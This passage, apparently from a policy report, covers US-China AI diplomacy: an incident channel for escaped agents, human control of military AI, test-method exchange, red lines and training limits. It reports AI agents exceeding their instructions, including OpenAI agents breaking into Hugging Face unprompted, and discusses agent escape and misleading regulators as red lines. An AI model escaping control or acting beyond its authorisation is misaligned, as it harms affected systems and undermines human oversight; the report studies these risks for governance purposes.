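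Washington could tell Beijing which company and model were involved, what the test was, when the agent escaped and whether the company had stopped it. Beijing would have good reason to doubt all of it, since an American intelligence agency caught in the same network could tell the same story. Zilan Qian told Channel 4 News that the two sides need a channel so that they can persuade each other that an agent acted on its own. Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua University, thought such an incident would be more dangerous the less the two countries trusted each other.

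How far a message should change Beijing's mind depends on how much more likely Washington would be to send it after an accident than after a deliberate attack. Suppose Beijing initially sees a 30% chance that the intrusion was an accident. Washington would say "it was an accident" 90% of the time if that were true and 60% of the time if it were covering up an operation. Beijing's estimate should then rise only to 39%:

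(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6) = 0.39

Now suppose that Washington also lists every machine the agent entered and explains how to lock the agent out. Washington might do this 80% of the time after an accident but only 10% of the time after a deliberate operation, because the list would destroy its spies' access. The estimated chance that the incident was an accident would rise to 77%. These percentages are invented, but they show why a useful warning has to contain details that a spy would want to keep secret.

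Beijing could check such a list against the power company's machines. It could also see whether the activity stopped when Washington said it would, and whether the same agents had attacked targets elsewhere. An agent that had broken into an American company and an Australian health system on the same day would look much less like a weapon aimed at China. A warning that arrived before the Chinese had noticed anything would be even more convincing.

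The American company might object to sharing this much, because explaining how its agent got in may reveal a software flaw that Chinese hackers could use against other targets. The company would also have to rely on records that the agent couldn't alter, such as a separately stored copy of everything the model wrote.

A mistake could be much worse than a power cut. Al-Sayed warns that an agent might reach military or nuclear command networks, which are entangled with other systems. She notes that American policy leaves open a nuclear response to some non-nuclear attacks, possibly including cyberattacks. China says it would never use nuclear weapons first, so under the two countries' stated policies, the nuclear danger is greater if a Chinese agent gets into American systems than the reverse.

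### Stolen weights, market crashes and borrowed tools

A government has much less incentive to report the theft of a model than an agent's escape. If criminals stole the weights of a frontier American model, Washington would have to tell Beijing that a system Chinese companies would want to study was outside its owner's control. Washington might also suspect that the thieves were Chinese. In September, American agencies said Chinese companies had probably carried out their distillation campaigns with "Chinese government awareness", according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*.

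Washington would therefore probably stay silent until copies were spreading and it had little left to protect. Even a late warning could help Chinese banks and hospitals if it described which flaws the model could exploit. Bessent seemed interested in this problem in May, when he said the two governments would start talks, probably within four to eight weeks, on a protocol to keep powerful models away from non-state groups. They did not announce a protocol in September.

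Stephen Wu, who runs an investment fund, asked in The Straits Times whether a market crash would count as an incident. Nobody may know at first whether AI caused a crash. After the "flash crash" of May 2010, when American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes, regulators took nearly five months to publish their explanation. Anyone who traded on a private warning could also make a fortune. But Bessent and He Lifeng already run economic policy talks, so they are better placed to handle a crash than a runaway agent. They could call each other without deciding whether it was an AI incident.

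The channel would be least useful when a third party attacks with AI that anyone can download. Suppose a gang in another country runs Moonshot's Kimi K3 on its own computers to attack an American hospital. Moonshot would have no record of the gang's requests. Beijing could truthfully say that it knew nothing, and Washington would have no quick way to confirm that.

Suspected break-ins at American agencies show how hard it is to identify hackers from the tool they use. On 4 December, the New York Times reported that hackers linked to China were suspected of using Artex, an AI hacking tool, against systems connected to the CIA, the FBI and the Agriculture Department, according to Gulf News' *US agency breaches raise alarm*. Artex is open-source, and researchers had found more than 1,600 of its control panels exposed online by early November. The FBI warned that month that intruders using Artex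 had sometimes gained privileged access to a network in under three hours, but its alert did not link the tool to these breaches or blame China for them.

China's embassy denied involvement and called for new international rules on cybersecurity, according to The Straits Times' *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports*. Elmgren and Koh would keep clearly hostile acts by a state, and arguments over who was responsible, out of the channel so that it doesn't fill up with accusations. But the two governments will often disagree about whether an attack was clearly hostile, and they hack each other constantly. "We spy on China, they spy on us," Trump told Fox News. That history makes it harder to believe a claim that a particular intrusion was an accident.

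### Earlier lines between rivals

The channel has several Cold War precedents. *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026) recounts that Washington and Moscow set up a hotline after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 and used it dozens of times. It carried written messages rather than calls to give leaders time to read carefully before replying.

The 1972 Incidents at Sea agreement gave American and Soviet crews rules for operating near each other, including a ban on simulated attacks, and their navies met every year to review what had gone wrong. The AI channel connects the two sides but sets no rules of behaviour. In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) classes the channel as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that makes rivals more transparent to each other, and notes that it comes with no enforcement or verification.

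The staff of the 1987 nuclear centres also had routine messages to send, because arms control treaties required regular notifications. No treaty requires anything similar for AI. Unless the two governments set a low threshold for reporting or schedule regular exchanges, the people at each end could go months without using the line.

In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren recommend a standing AI dialogue closer to the 1998 maritime agreement between the American and Chinese militaries, which provides for regular consultations on safety at sea. Officials would agree on definitions, share information routinely, settle how to notify each other and review each incident afterwards. Godek and Elmgren argue that such arrangements last when meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides benefit.

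China's record in crises is discouraging. The table draws on Freeman and McFarland's history.

| Crisis | What the Americans tried | Chinese response |
|---|---|---|
| US bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade, 1999 | President Clinton called Jiang Zemin | Jiang refused the call for several days |
| Collision of US and Chinese military aircraft, 2001 | The US ambassador called the foreign ministry | It answered after 12 hours |
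| Chinese fears of a US attack before the election, 2020 | General Mark Milley used the defence telephone link | His counterpart took the call |
| Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, 2022 | Milley and Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin sought contact | They could not reach their counterparts |
| US shooting down of a Chinese balloon, 2023 | Austin requested a call on the defence telephone link | China refused |

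Elmgren and Koh write that calls on the leaders' hotline after the 2001 collision went unanswered. Both accounts could be right, since the ambassador was calling the foreign ministry rather than using the hotline.

Freeman and McFarland give several reasons for the silence. Chinese leaders tend to see crisis lines as "seatbelts for speeders", which make it safer for American forces to take risks near China. They may also want to use a crisis to gain leverage. And junior officials can't speak to a foreign government until the top leadership has settled on a response, which can take days.

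The call in 2020 got through because Beijing feared an attack and wanted reassurance. An American AI agent in a Chinese power grid would cause much the same fear, so Beijing would have a strong reason to answer. If a Chinese agent got into an American grid, Beijing would be embarrassed and accused, much as it was in 2023, and might well say nothing. So the line is likely to work better for American accidents than for Chinese ones. It would still be useful, because the best-known break-ins of 2026 all involved American models.

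China may also have more interest in answering messages about AI than about ships and aircraft. Its 2025 national emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, and Xi has singled out loss of control over technology as a concern, according to Elmgren and Koh. Responding to a warning about a runaway agent also wouldn't require China to accept American patrols off its coast.

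### The military memorandum

Delays evidently come from the American side too. The two militaries have made slow progress on the crisis memorandum that Beijing revealed in September because officials in the Trump administration disagree about it, according to South China Morning Post reporting in The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says*.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced in November 2025 that the two countries would set up military channels to calm tensions. Thirteen months later, no signed text has surfaced, but officers have kept meeting. A working group on crisis communications met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and another, under the 1998 maritime agreement, met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November.

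The memorandum could eventually help if, say, an AI-controlled naval drone hit a Chinese ship. It would do little about an incident involving a private company's AI agent in a power grid, because defence officials on either side would have to rely on someone else to tell them what had happened.

### Regular contact, silence and deception

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American nonprofit, wants the two governments to develop "a habit of talking" before they need it (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). In *Ahead of Beijing*, Kelly and Beall describe their preparatory work in Shanghai and Beijing this spring, where they tested frameworks and built relationships. They argue that AI poses risks neither country can manage alone, so working together on them isn't a concession.

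The 2020 call supports their case for preparation. Freeman and McFarland credit part of its success to unofficial contacts who had told the Pentagon about China's fears. For AI, regular exchanges would also let technicians agree on what a report should contain and check whether the equipment works. But these exchanges need support from capable agencies. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that the leaders will have produced "a channel rather than a process" if nobody can evaluate models or define thresholds.

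Even with regular contact, Beijing could go silent in a crisis, as it did in 2022. A text-only line might reduce this problem. Freeman and McFarland cite a proposal by the risk researcher Christian Ruhl for one that lets the recipient confirm a message has arrived without formally replying. A junior Chinese official could confirm receipt without waiting for the Politburo, and the power company could start using the technical details at once.

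Deception is harder to design against. A government could use the line to pass off an attack as an accident, or report an invented incident to see how the other side reacts. Frequent reports of small incidents would let each side check the other's honesty, and a government caught lying about a minor break-in would be less likely to be believed about a major one. But a government could also tell the truth for years and then lie about a major incident. So even after a long record of accurate reports, Beijing would need to inspect the power company's machines before it accepted Washington's account.

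## Human control of military decisions

The Shenzhen understanding on military AI followed a narrower statement on nuclear weapons. In Lima on 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said the two countries had never made this statement before.

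China's account nearly matches the American one. *Xi meets Biden in Lima* (2024), from China's Ministry of Commerce, reports that the presidents "stressed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The Chinese original, by the Xinhua reporters 韩 and 杨, reads 应维持由人类控制核武器使用的决定, which means the same.

The White House added that both leaders wanted to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner". Neither Chinese version includes that sentence, so the two accounts match only on nuclear weapons. Even that agreement was hard to reach, because China had reportedly resisted nuclear arms talks for months, according to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes*.

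The Shenzhen understanding of November 2026 is much broader, but no written statement records it, so its wording comes from Bessent's CNBC interview. According to AsiaOne, he said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". The Pentagon, not Bessent's Treasury, would have to carry out the promise.

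In Xinhua's readout, Xi's more general sentence reads 确保人工智能始终处于人类控制之下, or "ensure that AI always remains under human control". "Control" is stronger than Bessent's "involved", but Xi had already used much the same phrase at the White House in September, so his wording is little evidence that he agreed to anything new about weapons.

### In the loop, on the loop and out of it

Military planners usually distinguish weapons by what a person has to do before an attack goes ahead.

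| Arrangement | The person's part | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | Approves each attack | The weapon holds its fire |
| Human on the loop | Watches, and can stop an attack | The weapon attacks |
| Full autonomy | Sets the task and starts the system | The weapon attacks, and nobody can stop it in time |

One weapon can often work in all three ways, depending on a software setting. A supervisor who is nominally on the loop may also be too slow to intervene, for example if the system fires two seconds after it finds a target and the supervisor needs five seconds to react.

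The term "autonomous weapons" also has no agreed definition, according to Tan (2026) in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. Some people reserve "autonomous" for weapons that nobody can stop, while the Pentagon applies it to supervised weapons too.

### "Involved", "major" and "autonomous"

In a single interview, Bessent described a rule covering "any military decisions" that AI makes and a narrower one covering only "major" actions. He later repeated the narrower rule, saying both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". An AI-controlled drone that fired at a single truck without human involvement would break the broader rule but probably not the narrower one.

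A human can be "involved" in a military action while doing very little, as when a general approves a month-long campaign or a technician switches on a machine. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* raises the question of whether approval of a whole operation would be enough or a commander would have to confirm every strike. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how much involvement it expects, what makes an action "major" or how anyone would monitor compliance. The presidents may never have discussed these questions, since they also left their "minimum guardrails" undefined.

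"Major" could refer to the size of an attack or to its consequences. One missile fired at a radar used to detect nuclear attacks could start a war, while an army might make hundreds of drone strikes along a front line on an ordinary day. A threshold based on size would therefore miss some of the most dangerous decisions.

### Four difficult cases

**Missile defence.** A ship's radar cannot detect objects below the horizon. If the radar is 20 metres above the water and an incoming missile flies at five metres, the crew can first detect it about 28 kilometres away. A missile travelling at 300 metres a second would hit the ship 92 seconds later, and one three times as fast would take 31 seconds. If ten of the slower missiles arrived together and an officer needed ten seconds to approve each interception, approving all ten would take 100 seconds, longer than the missiles would take to reach the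 ship.

Navies have defences that can fire automatically while the crew watches. Under Bessent's account this is probably acceptable, because someone chose to switch on the automatic mode and shooting down a missile is not a major action. A rule requiring human approval for every shot would leave the ship nearly defenceless, and neither the US nor the Chinese navy would follow it.

Drones cause an estimated 70% of Russian casualties in Ukraine, according to The Korea Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* (2026). Both sides jam the radio links between drones and their operators. A drone that can choose its own targets can keep operating without the link, so autonomy appeals to any army that expects jamming.

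If an officer launches a swarm against a column of tanks and then loses contact, the swarm could attack something else without clearly breaking the Shenzhen understanding, because the officer was involved in the launch. How much control the officer keeps depends on the limits set beforehand. Drones that fly at 20 metres a second and have half an hour of battery left could reach targets anywhere in an area of about 4,000 square kilometres. If their software confined them to a five-kilometre square, they could attack less than 1% of that area.

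In a cyber operation, an officer might order an AI agent to disable one air defence network. The agent would make thousands of decisions about which machines to enter and what to change, too quickly for anyone to approve each one. It might also do more than intended, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face.

People may not know whether such an operation is "major" until it is over. In 2017, Russian military hackers released NotPetya, malicious software aimed mainly at Ukraine. People had ordered the attack, but it still spread to companies around the world and caused billions of dollars of damage.

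A commander who approves each target in seconds is plainly in the loop, because no strike happens without approval, but may miss most of the software's mistakes. Suppose the software proposes 1,000 targets and 100 of them are wrong. A reviewer who spends ten minutes on each target might catch 80 of the mistakes but would need 167 hours. One who spends 20 seconds on each would finish in less than six hours but might catch only ten, leaving 90 wrong targets on the list instead of 20.

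Those error rates are invented, but the 20 seconds comes from an Israeli intelligence officer, who told +972 Magazine in 2024 of spending about that long on each target that a system called Lavender had suggested. Israel's military replied that its analysts check each target independently.

More time does not help a reviewer who sees only the computer's output. In March 2003 an American Patriot battery in the Gulf shot down a British Tornado jet, killing its two crew, after the battery's computer classified the aircraft as an incoming missile. The operators had about a minute to decide. They were involved in the decision by any definition, but they had little independent information to check the computer's classification.

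AI can also improve human control. Some targeting experts hope that software will compare proposed targets with public sources such as Google Maps and flag anomalies for a person to examine, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A useful rule would therefore be based on whether the reviewer has the time, information and authority to reject a target. An army could test this by planting known errors in target lists during exercises and counting how many its officers reject.

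### The Pentagon's rules

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. The directive doesn't ban such weapons, but it requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a looser standard than the "meaningful human control" that campaigners want.

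Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use, though they can waive this requirement in an emergency. Supervised systems that defend ships and bases against sudden attack do not need this approval. An autonomous weapon must operate only within the time and area its commander intended, and if it cannot, it must stop or request instructions. The directive does not cover cyber operations.

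The Trump administration has wanted to change these rules since at least June, when the president signed a security memorandum giving the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. The deadline passed in early September, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version. The memorandum also bars AI companies from disabling models the armed forces are using, according to *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands* (Constantin, 2026). This keeps control with the military, but it also means fewer people could stop a faulty system.

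The Pentagon had already revised its targeting doctrine in April without announcing it, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. The document describes current systems as ones in which "a human initiates actions" and anticipates ones in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring", a shift from having humans in the loop to having them on the loop. It also warns that the speed of war and adversaries' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

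The same document cautions against relying too heavily on AI and keeps commanders responsible for what happens in their area. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the Pentagon's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The word "critical" is as open to interpretation as "major". Anthropic, which supplies the Pentagon, fell out with it over Anthropic's argument that AI isn't reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that people should make the final decision to use force.

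### The Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September, six days after Xi's visit to the White House, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. It would buy autonomous and robotic systems and spread them across the armed forces. The Pentagon intends to test them in realistic exercises and, when possible, in combat, according to Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026).

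The command does not exist yet. Its target date is 1 October 2027, according to The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. Trump can create the command himself, but the Senate would have to confirm its commander, and the budget powers Hegseth wants may require a new law. A Pentagon memo published on 3 December called for a nominee by early January, though support in Congress looks tenuous, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*.

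The plans don't contradict what Bessent announced, because a military can buy thousands of autonomous drones and still have a person order each major attack. The army alone wants to speed up work on autonomous combat vehicles, artillery and missile systems so that units have them by the 2028 financial year. These plans make the meaning of "major" more important, because if the promise covers only large operations, most of what these weapons do will fall outside it.

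Congress could set a firmer limit. In June, Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat, introduced two bills meant to preserve human judgment and accountability as the military adopts AI, Frudd reported, but neither has passed.

### China's definition and its army's aims

China has not published a comparable rule for its own forces. Its clearest position is a paper it submitted to UN talks in 2022, which divides autonomous weapons into acceptable and unacceptable ones. An unacceptable weapon has five characteristics:

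- it is lethal
- no human intervenes or has control at any point in its task
- nobody can stop it once it has started
- it kills indiscriminately
- it learns by itself in ways that exceed human expectations.

China's wording allows for further characteristics, but most analysts read it as requiring all five together. Hardly any weapon an army would want has all five, because commanders have little use for one they can't aim or switch off. China can therefore support a ban on unacceptable weapons while building highly autonomous ones. The table applies both countries' positions to the four cases.

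| Case | Pentagon directive | China's UN definition |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic missile defence | Allowed, usually without senior review | Acceptable, because the crew can switch it off |
| Swarm that has lost contact | Allowed within limits set beforehand | Probably acceptable if it can tell targets apart |
| Cyber operation | Not covered | Not covered unless it kills |
| Target list approved in seconds | Allowed if the judgment is "appropriate" | Acceptable |

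The two governments could both sincerely promise that AI won't be "autonomous" in major military actions but mean different things by it. Under the Pentagon's definition, the promise would rule out a major attack that AI began under a person's supervision, while under China's it would rule out almost nothing.

The People's Liberation Army (PLA) has strong reasons to want to give machines more autonomy. It has tried to use AI to make decisions faster and act before its adversaries can, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA. China's 2019 defence white paper described "intelligent warfare" as "on the horizon". None of this shows how much the PLA already leaves to machines, and outsiders know much less about its practice than about the Pentagon's.

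The Communist Party's insistence on controlling the army, however, favors keeping humans in charge. A party that places political officers in military units to keep commanders loyal has reason to distrust a machine that acts on its own. That concern is strongest for decisions that could start a war and weakest for a drone attacking a tank once fighting has begun. The word "major" roughly separates these two kinds of decision.

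### The military AI summits

Governments have also met since 2023 to discuss responsible military use of AI. Their declarations are voluntary and fairly general, yet American and Chinese support has declined.

| Summit | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

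In A Coruña, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the declaration, and the United States and China were not among them. Both may still accept some limits. China stayed out of the Seoul document, but two months later in Lima, Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Beijing may find a promise easier to make when Washington makes the same one. Trump seems to have a similar preference, since he rejects international rules on AI but talks of joint guardrails with Xi.

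### Is a promise worth anything if nobody can check it?

A drone that needs a person's approval to attack looks the same as one that doesn't, and a software update can remove the requirement. Neither side can use satellites to check for human control, as they once did to count missile silos. Even after an attack, the victim might not be able to tell whether a person had approved it.

The worst precedent is the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which has no inspection system. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme for nearly two decades. A similar promise about AI might falsely reassure the side that kept it.

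Whether such a promise can work depends on what each side would gain by cheating. Suppose a government gives a score of 10 to the outcome where both countries keep people in charge, 4 to the one where both automate, and 0 to being the only one that holds back. If it would score 8 by automating alone, and it puts the chance that its rival will hold back at p, then it should hold back too when:

10p > 8p + 4(1 − p)

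This is true whenever p is above two-thirds. A promise that raised the government's estimate from 60% to 70% would change its decision, even if the government had no way to check the promise. But if automating alone would score 12, the government does better by automating regardless of what its rival does, so a promise would not change its decision.

Chinese experts have described AI competition as like the second situation. Li Yan, who directs an institute at a state think tank in Beijing, calls it a prisoner's dilemma in *習近平訪美｜華盛頓會晤勾勒中美人工智能共處新輪廓* (2026). Li writes that neither country will stop alone because each fears losing the initiative in fields that include military AI. The Pentagon's targeting doctrine reflects the same fear, citing adversaries' progress as a reason for full autonomy.

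A promise to keep humans in control of fast tactical weapons would probably make little difference. A fighter aircraft that waits for human permission to fire may lose to one that doesn't, so each air force will expect the other to automate. A promise is more likely to make a difference for decisions to start a war, because automating them brings much less advantage and a mistake would do much more harm.

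Promises also affect arguments within a government. An American officer or senator who wanted to keep a person in charge of some weapon could cite what Bessent announced. Chinese officers could cite only Xi's general sentence. But both statements are vague, so a colleague who preferred speed could reply that a person had been "involved".

Liao supports the understanding but warns that, unless the two countries define which decisions humans must make, commanders under wartime pressure may rely on machine recommendations. He also told VOA that there are too few concrete scenarios showing how an AI error could start or prolong a war. Working through such scenarios would be a modest task for the two governments' AI dialogue, since they could discuss hypothetical weapons without disclosing anything about their own.

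### Why nuclear weapons are the easiest case

Nuclear decisions are rare, and leaders already insist on making them personally, so a president who promises to keep that power gives up nothing he wants. Leaders also have more time to decide than missile defence allows. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, and submarines that survive an attack can retaliate days later, so a country gains little by having a machine respond in seconds.

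The main reason to automate nuclear launches is the fear that a surprise attack could kill a country's leaders before they could respond. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter for that situation during the Cold War, but it left the final launch to officers in a bunker. China may feel more of this pressure than it used to, because it is developing, according to the Pentagon, the ability to launch its missiles on warning of an attack, before the incoming missiles land.

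The Lima sentence also covers only "the decision to use" nuclear weapons, not the information behind it. Under that wording, an AI system could analyse satellite data, conclude that an attack was under way and recommend a response, as long as a person gave the order. American policy was already broader. In its 2022 nuclear review, the Biden administration promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision.

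In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning computer reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more than five. He was drawing on knowledge of American strategy that the computer didn't have. If AI systems produced the warning, the assessment and the list of options, the leader deciding how to respond might have no one like Petrov to consult.

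Extending the Lima promise to early warning would therefore make it more valuable but also harder to agree on. Both militaries have good reasons to use AI to sort sensor data, and AI could cause false alarms but, if accurate, could also prevent them. A workable version might let AI analyse the data but require a trained officer to examine the original signals before any warning reached the president.

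## Shared testing and limits on development

The incident channel and the promise about weapons would not limit which models either country builds. Other proposals deal with the models themselves, and range from exchanging test methods to banning large training runs. The proposals that would reduce the danger most would also require each side to reveal or give up the most.

### Exchanging test methods

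Bessent's November remark about sharing best practices for testing models before release also reached Chinese readers. 凤凰网's *贝森特：美方将在APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”事宜* (2026) reported that he hoped to exchange testing standards for large models. The article said that China's ambassador, Xie Feng, spoke at the same dinner about cooperation on trade, science and culture rather than testing.

The test procedure can affect a result as much as the model does. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of completing a cyberattack each time it tries. A tester who allows one attempt will probably report that the model can't do it, while one who allows 20 has a 64% chance of seeing it succeed at least once. If American and Chinese testers used different procedures, each side might suspect the other of hiding or inventing a danger.

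| What one side shares | What the other gains | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Procedures, such as the number of attempts and the tools allowed | Comparable results | Small |
| Test questions | A ready-made test | Developers train on them, and dangerous questions may guide an attacker |
| Scores of unreleased models | Early warning | Reveals how far ahead or behind a country is |
| Successful ways round safeguards | A chance to fix its own models | Attackers can use them immediately |

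*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (McGurk and Mindermann, 2025) assesses joint research by whether it would advance dangerous capabilities, expose secrets or create opportunities for harm. It finds that shared protocols and research on verification may be suitable for cooperation.

*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025) found that Chinese tests focus less than American ones on abilities that matter for national security and more on politically sensitive content. It recommends that talks on technical standards focus on the safety of commercial products and leave out national security. Such talks would help companies that sell abroad but exclude hacking and biological weapons, two of the dangers Bessent wants to discuss.

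The two sides could compare methods on those subjects without handing over secrets. CAISI and a Chinese laboratory could each run private tests on the same open-weight models, such as Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS, and exchange only the scores. A large difference in scores would suggest that one side's method was missing something. An exchange on closed models would be less equal, because the United States can download many of the best Chinese models and test them without permission, while China would have to ask for proper access to Claude.

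### Rules against misuse

Neither government wants a terrorist group to get help with a biological weapon from an AI model, whichever country made it. Bessent has said future talks could cover the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) compare this task to keeping fissile material away from terrorists, which has long been a common interest of rival powers. They want states to track AI chips and protect model weights from theft, and companies to block dangerous requests, much as firms that make DNA to order can screen for known pathogens.

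A stricter rule would require tests before release. In one example from *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), developers would have to measure how much a new frontier model would help someone obtain weapons of mass destruction. If the risk was too high, they would have to reduce it before deploying the model widely. The governments would still need to agree on what level of risk is too high.

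The timing of tests matters most for open-weight models, because nobody can recall these models after release. Chinese models are about six months behind American ones, so a dangerous biological capability that an American company found and blocked in a closed model in January could appear in an open Chinese model by July.

A rule restricting open weights would hurt Chinese companies more than American ones, since publishing weights helps the Chinese companies win users abroad. Beijing may still accept one, given its proposed ban on exporting AI technology that generates malware.

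### Red lines

A red line forbids an ability or an act outright. The best-known list for AI comes from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, unofficial meetings of leading scientists from China, the West and elsewhere. In Beijing in March 2024, participants including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao agreed that no AI system should:

- copy or improve itself without people's explicit approval and help
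- unduly increase its own power
- substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction
- be able to carry out seriously harmful cyberattacks by itself
- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could cross the other lines.

These meetings don't bind any government, but they show that prominent scientists in both countries fear the same things, and they give diplomats wording they could use. That wording needs work, because a tester can't measure an "undue" increase in power. AI may also have already crossed the red line on cyberattacks, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without being told to. In Shanghai in July 2025, the scientists called for red lines that others could verify.

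Governments could also promise to limit their own conduct. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the two presidents declare that neither country will be the first to launch AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals, financial systems or elections. Neither side would have to open a data centre to the other, but proving a breach would be difficult because attackers can hide who they are and whether they used AI. Later, the two governments would exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential AI systems and announce major training runs in advance.

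### What China has proposed

China's proposals focus on who makes the rules and who gets access to the technology. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 calls for human control of AI and for testing based on risk. It also opposes exclusive groups that hold back other countries' AI. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a new AI cooperation organisation, WAICO. None of these proposals would cap the size of training runs.

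WAICO could help spread a rule that the United States and China had already agreed on. A ban on publishing models with dangerous biological skills, for example, would achieve little if developers could move to a third country. But the United States is not a member and is unlikely to join, because Trump opposes global rules. WAICO's training programmes are also very different from inspecting data centres.

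### A ceiling on training

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is one of the most detailed proposals for limiting AI development. MIRI, an American nonprofit, expects superintelligence built with anything like today's methods to cause human extinction. The agreement is meant to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades.

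The draft limits the number of operations used in training as a substitute for limiting dangerous abilities directly, because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes thresholds on training operations as an "initial filter" for models that may be risky.

| Activity | Rule in MIRI's draft |
|---|---|
| Training with more than 10²⁴ operations | Banned, with exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
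| Further training of existing models with more than 10²³ operations | Banned |
| Other training with more than 10²² operations | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it on site |
| Training with fewer than 10²² operations | Allowed without approval |
| Groups of chips more powerful than 16 H100s | Only in declared, monitored sites |

These limits are very low. The hypothetical pretraining run described earlier, at 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, is 12 times the ceiling, and even DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, used about three times as much computation as the draft would allow. Companies could keep selling access to their existing models but couldn't train true successors.

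Better algorithms would gradually make the ceiling less effective. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, while Epoch AI estimates a factor of six. At those rates, a training run at the ceiling could, after two years, match one that would originally have needed 9 or 36 times as much compute.

The draft would slow this by restricting research into more efficient training and better AI chips. These restrictions are probably its hardest part to enforce, because a few people can develop an idea without a large data centre. Enforcement would rely on interviews, whistleblower protection and monitoring of researchers. The draft estimates that about 5,000 of these researchers work at the top companies.

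The United States and China would initially run the agreement together, and either could veto important decisions. The draft provides for surprise inspections, with access to the site within 24 hours. But both countries have to approve each inspection, so either could block inspections on its own territory. A veto would look suspicious, and each side could still monitor the other with satellites and spies, but negotiators would need to fix this weakness.

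### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang reject a voluntary halt. They argue that militaries want the abilities it would forbid, and that a treaty without verification would be "toothless". They instead propose a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), named after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

Under MAIM, a government that seemed close to overwhelming superiority in AI would expect its rivals to disable its project. The rivals might start with spying and covert tampering, move on to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the great powers are already in this situation, because large data centres are hard to protect.

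Deterrence under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) doesn't require a negotiated limit, but it leaves each side guessing about what would provoke an attack. A project is in danger as soon as any rival believes it poses an unacceptable risk, so a false rumour could be enough to trigger an attack. MIRI's draft agreement instead sets a numerical limit.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that sabotage could lead to military escalation and would probably slow AI rather than stop it permanently. Better defences could make deterrence more dangerous, because if hacking and other sabotage stopped working, governments would have only missile strikes left to threaten.

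The two schemes have more in common than their aims suggest. MIRI's draft also allows sabotage and military strikes as a last resort, while Hendrycks and colleagues want inspections so that nobody attacks a data centre that is only serving customers. Both schemes require governments to know what a data centre is doing.

### What an inspector could see

Suppose a company secretly starts a training run of 10²⁵ operations, ten times MIRI's ceiling, on chips that each do 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. The run would need:

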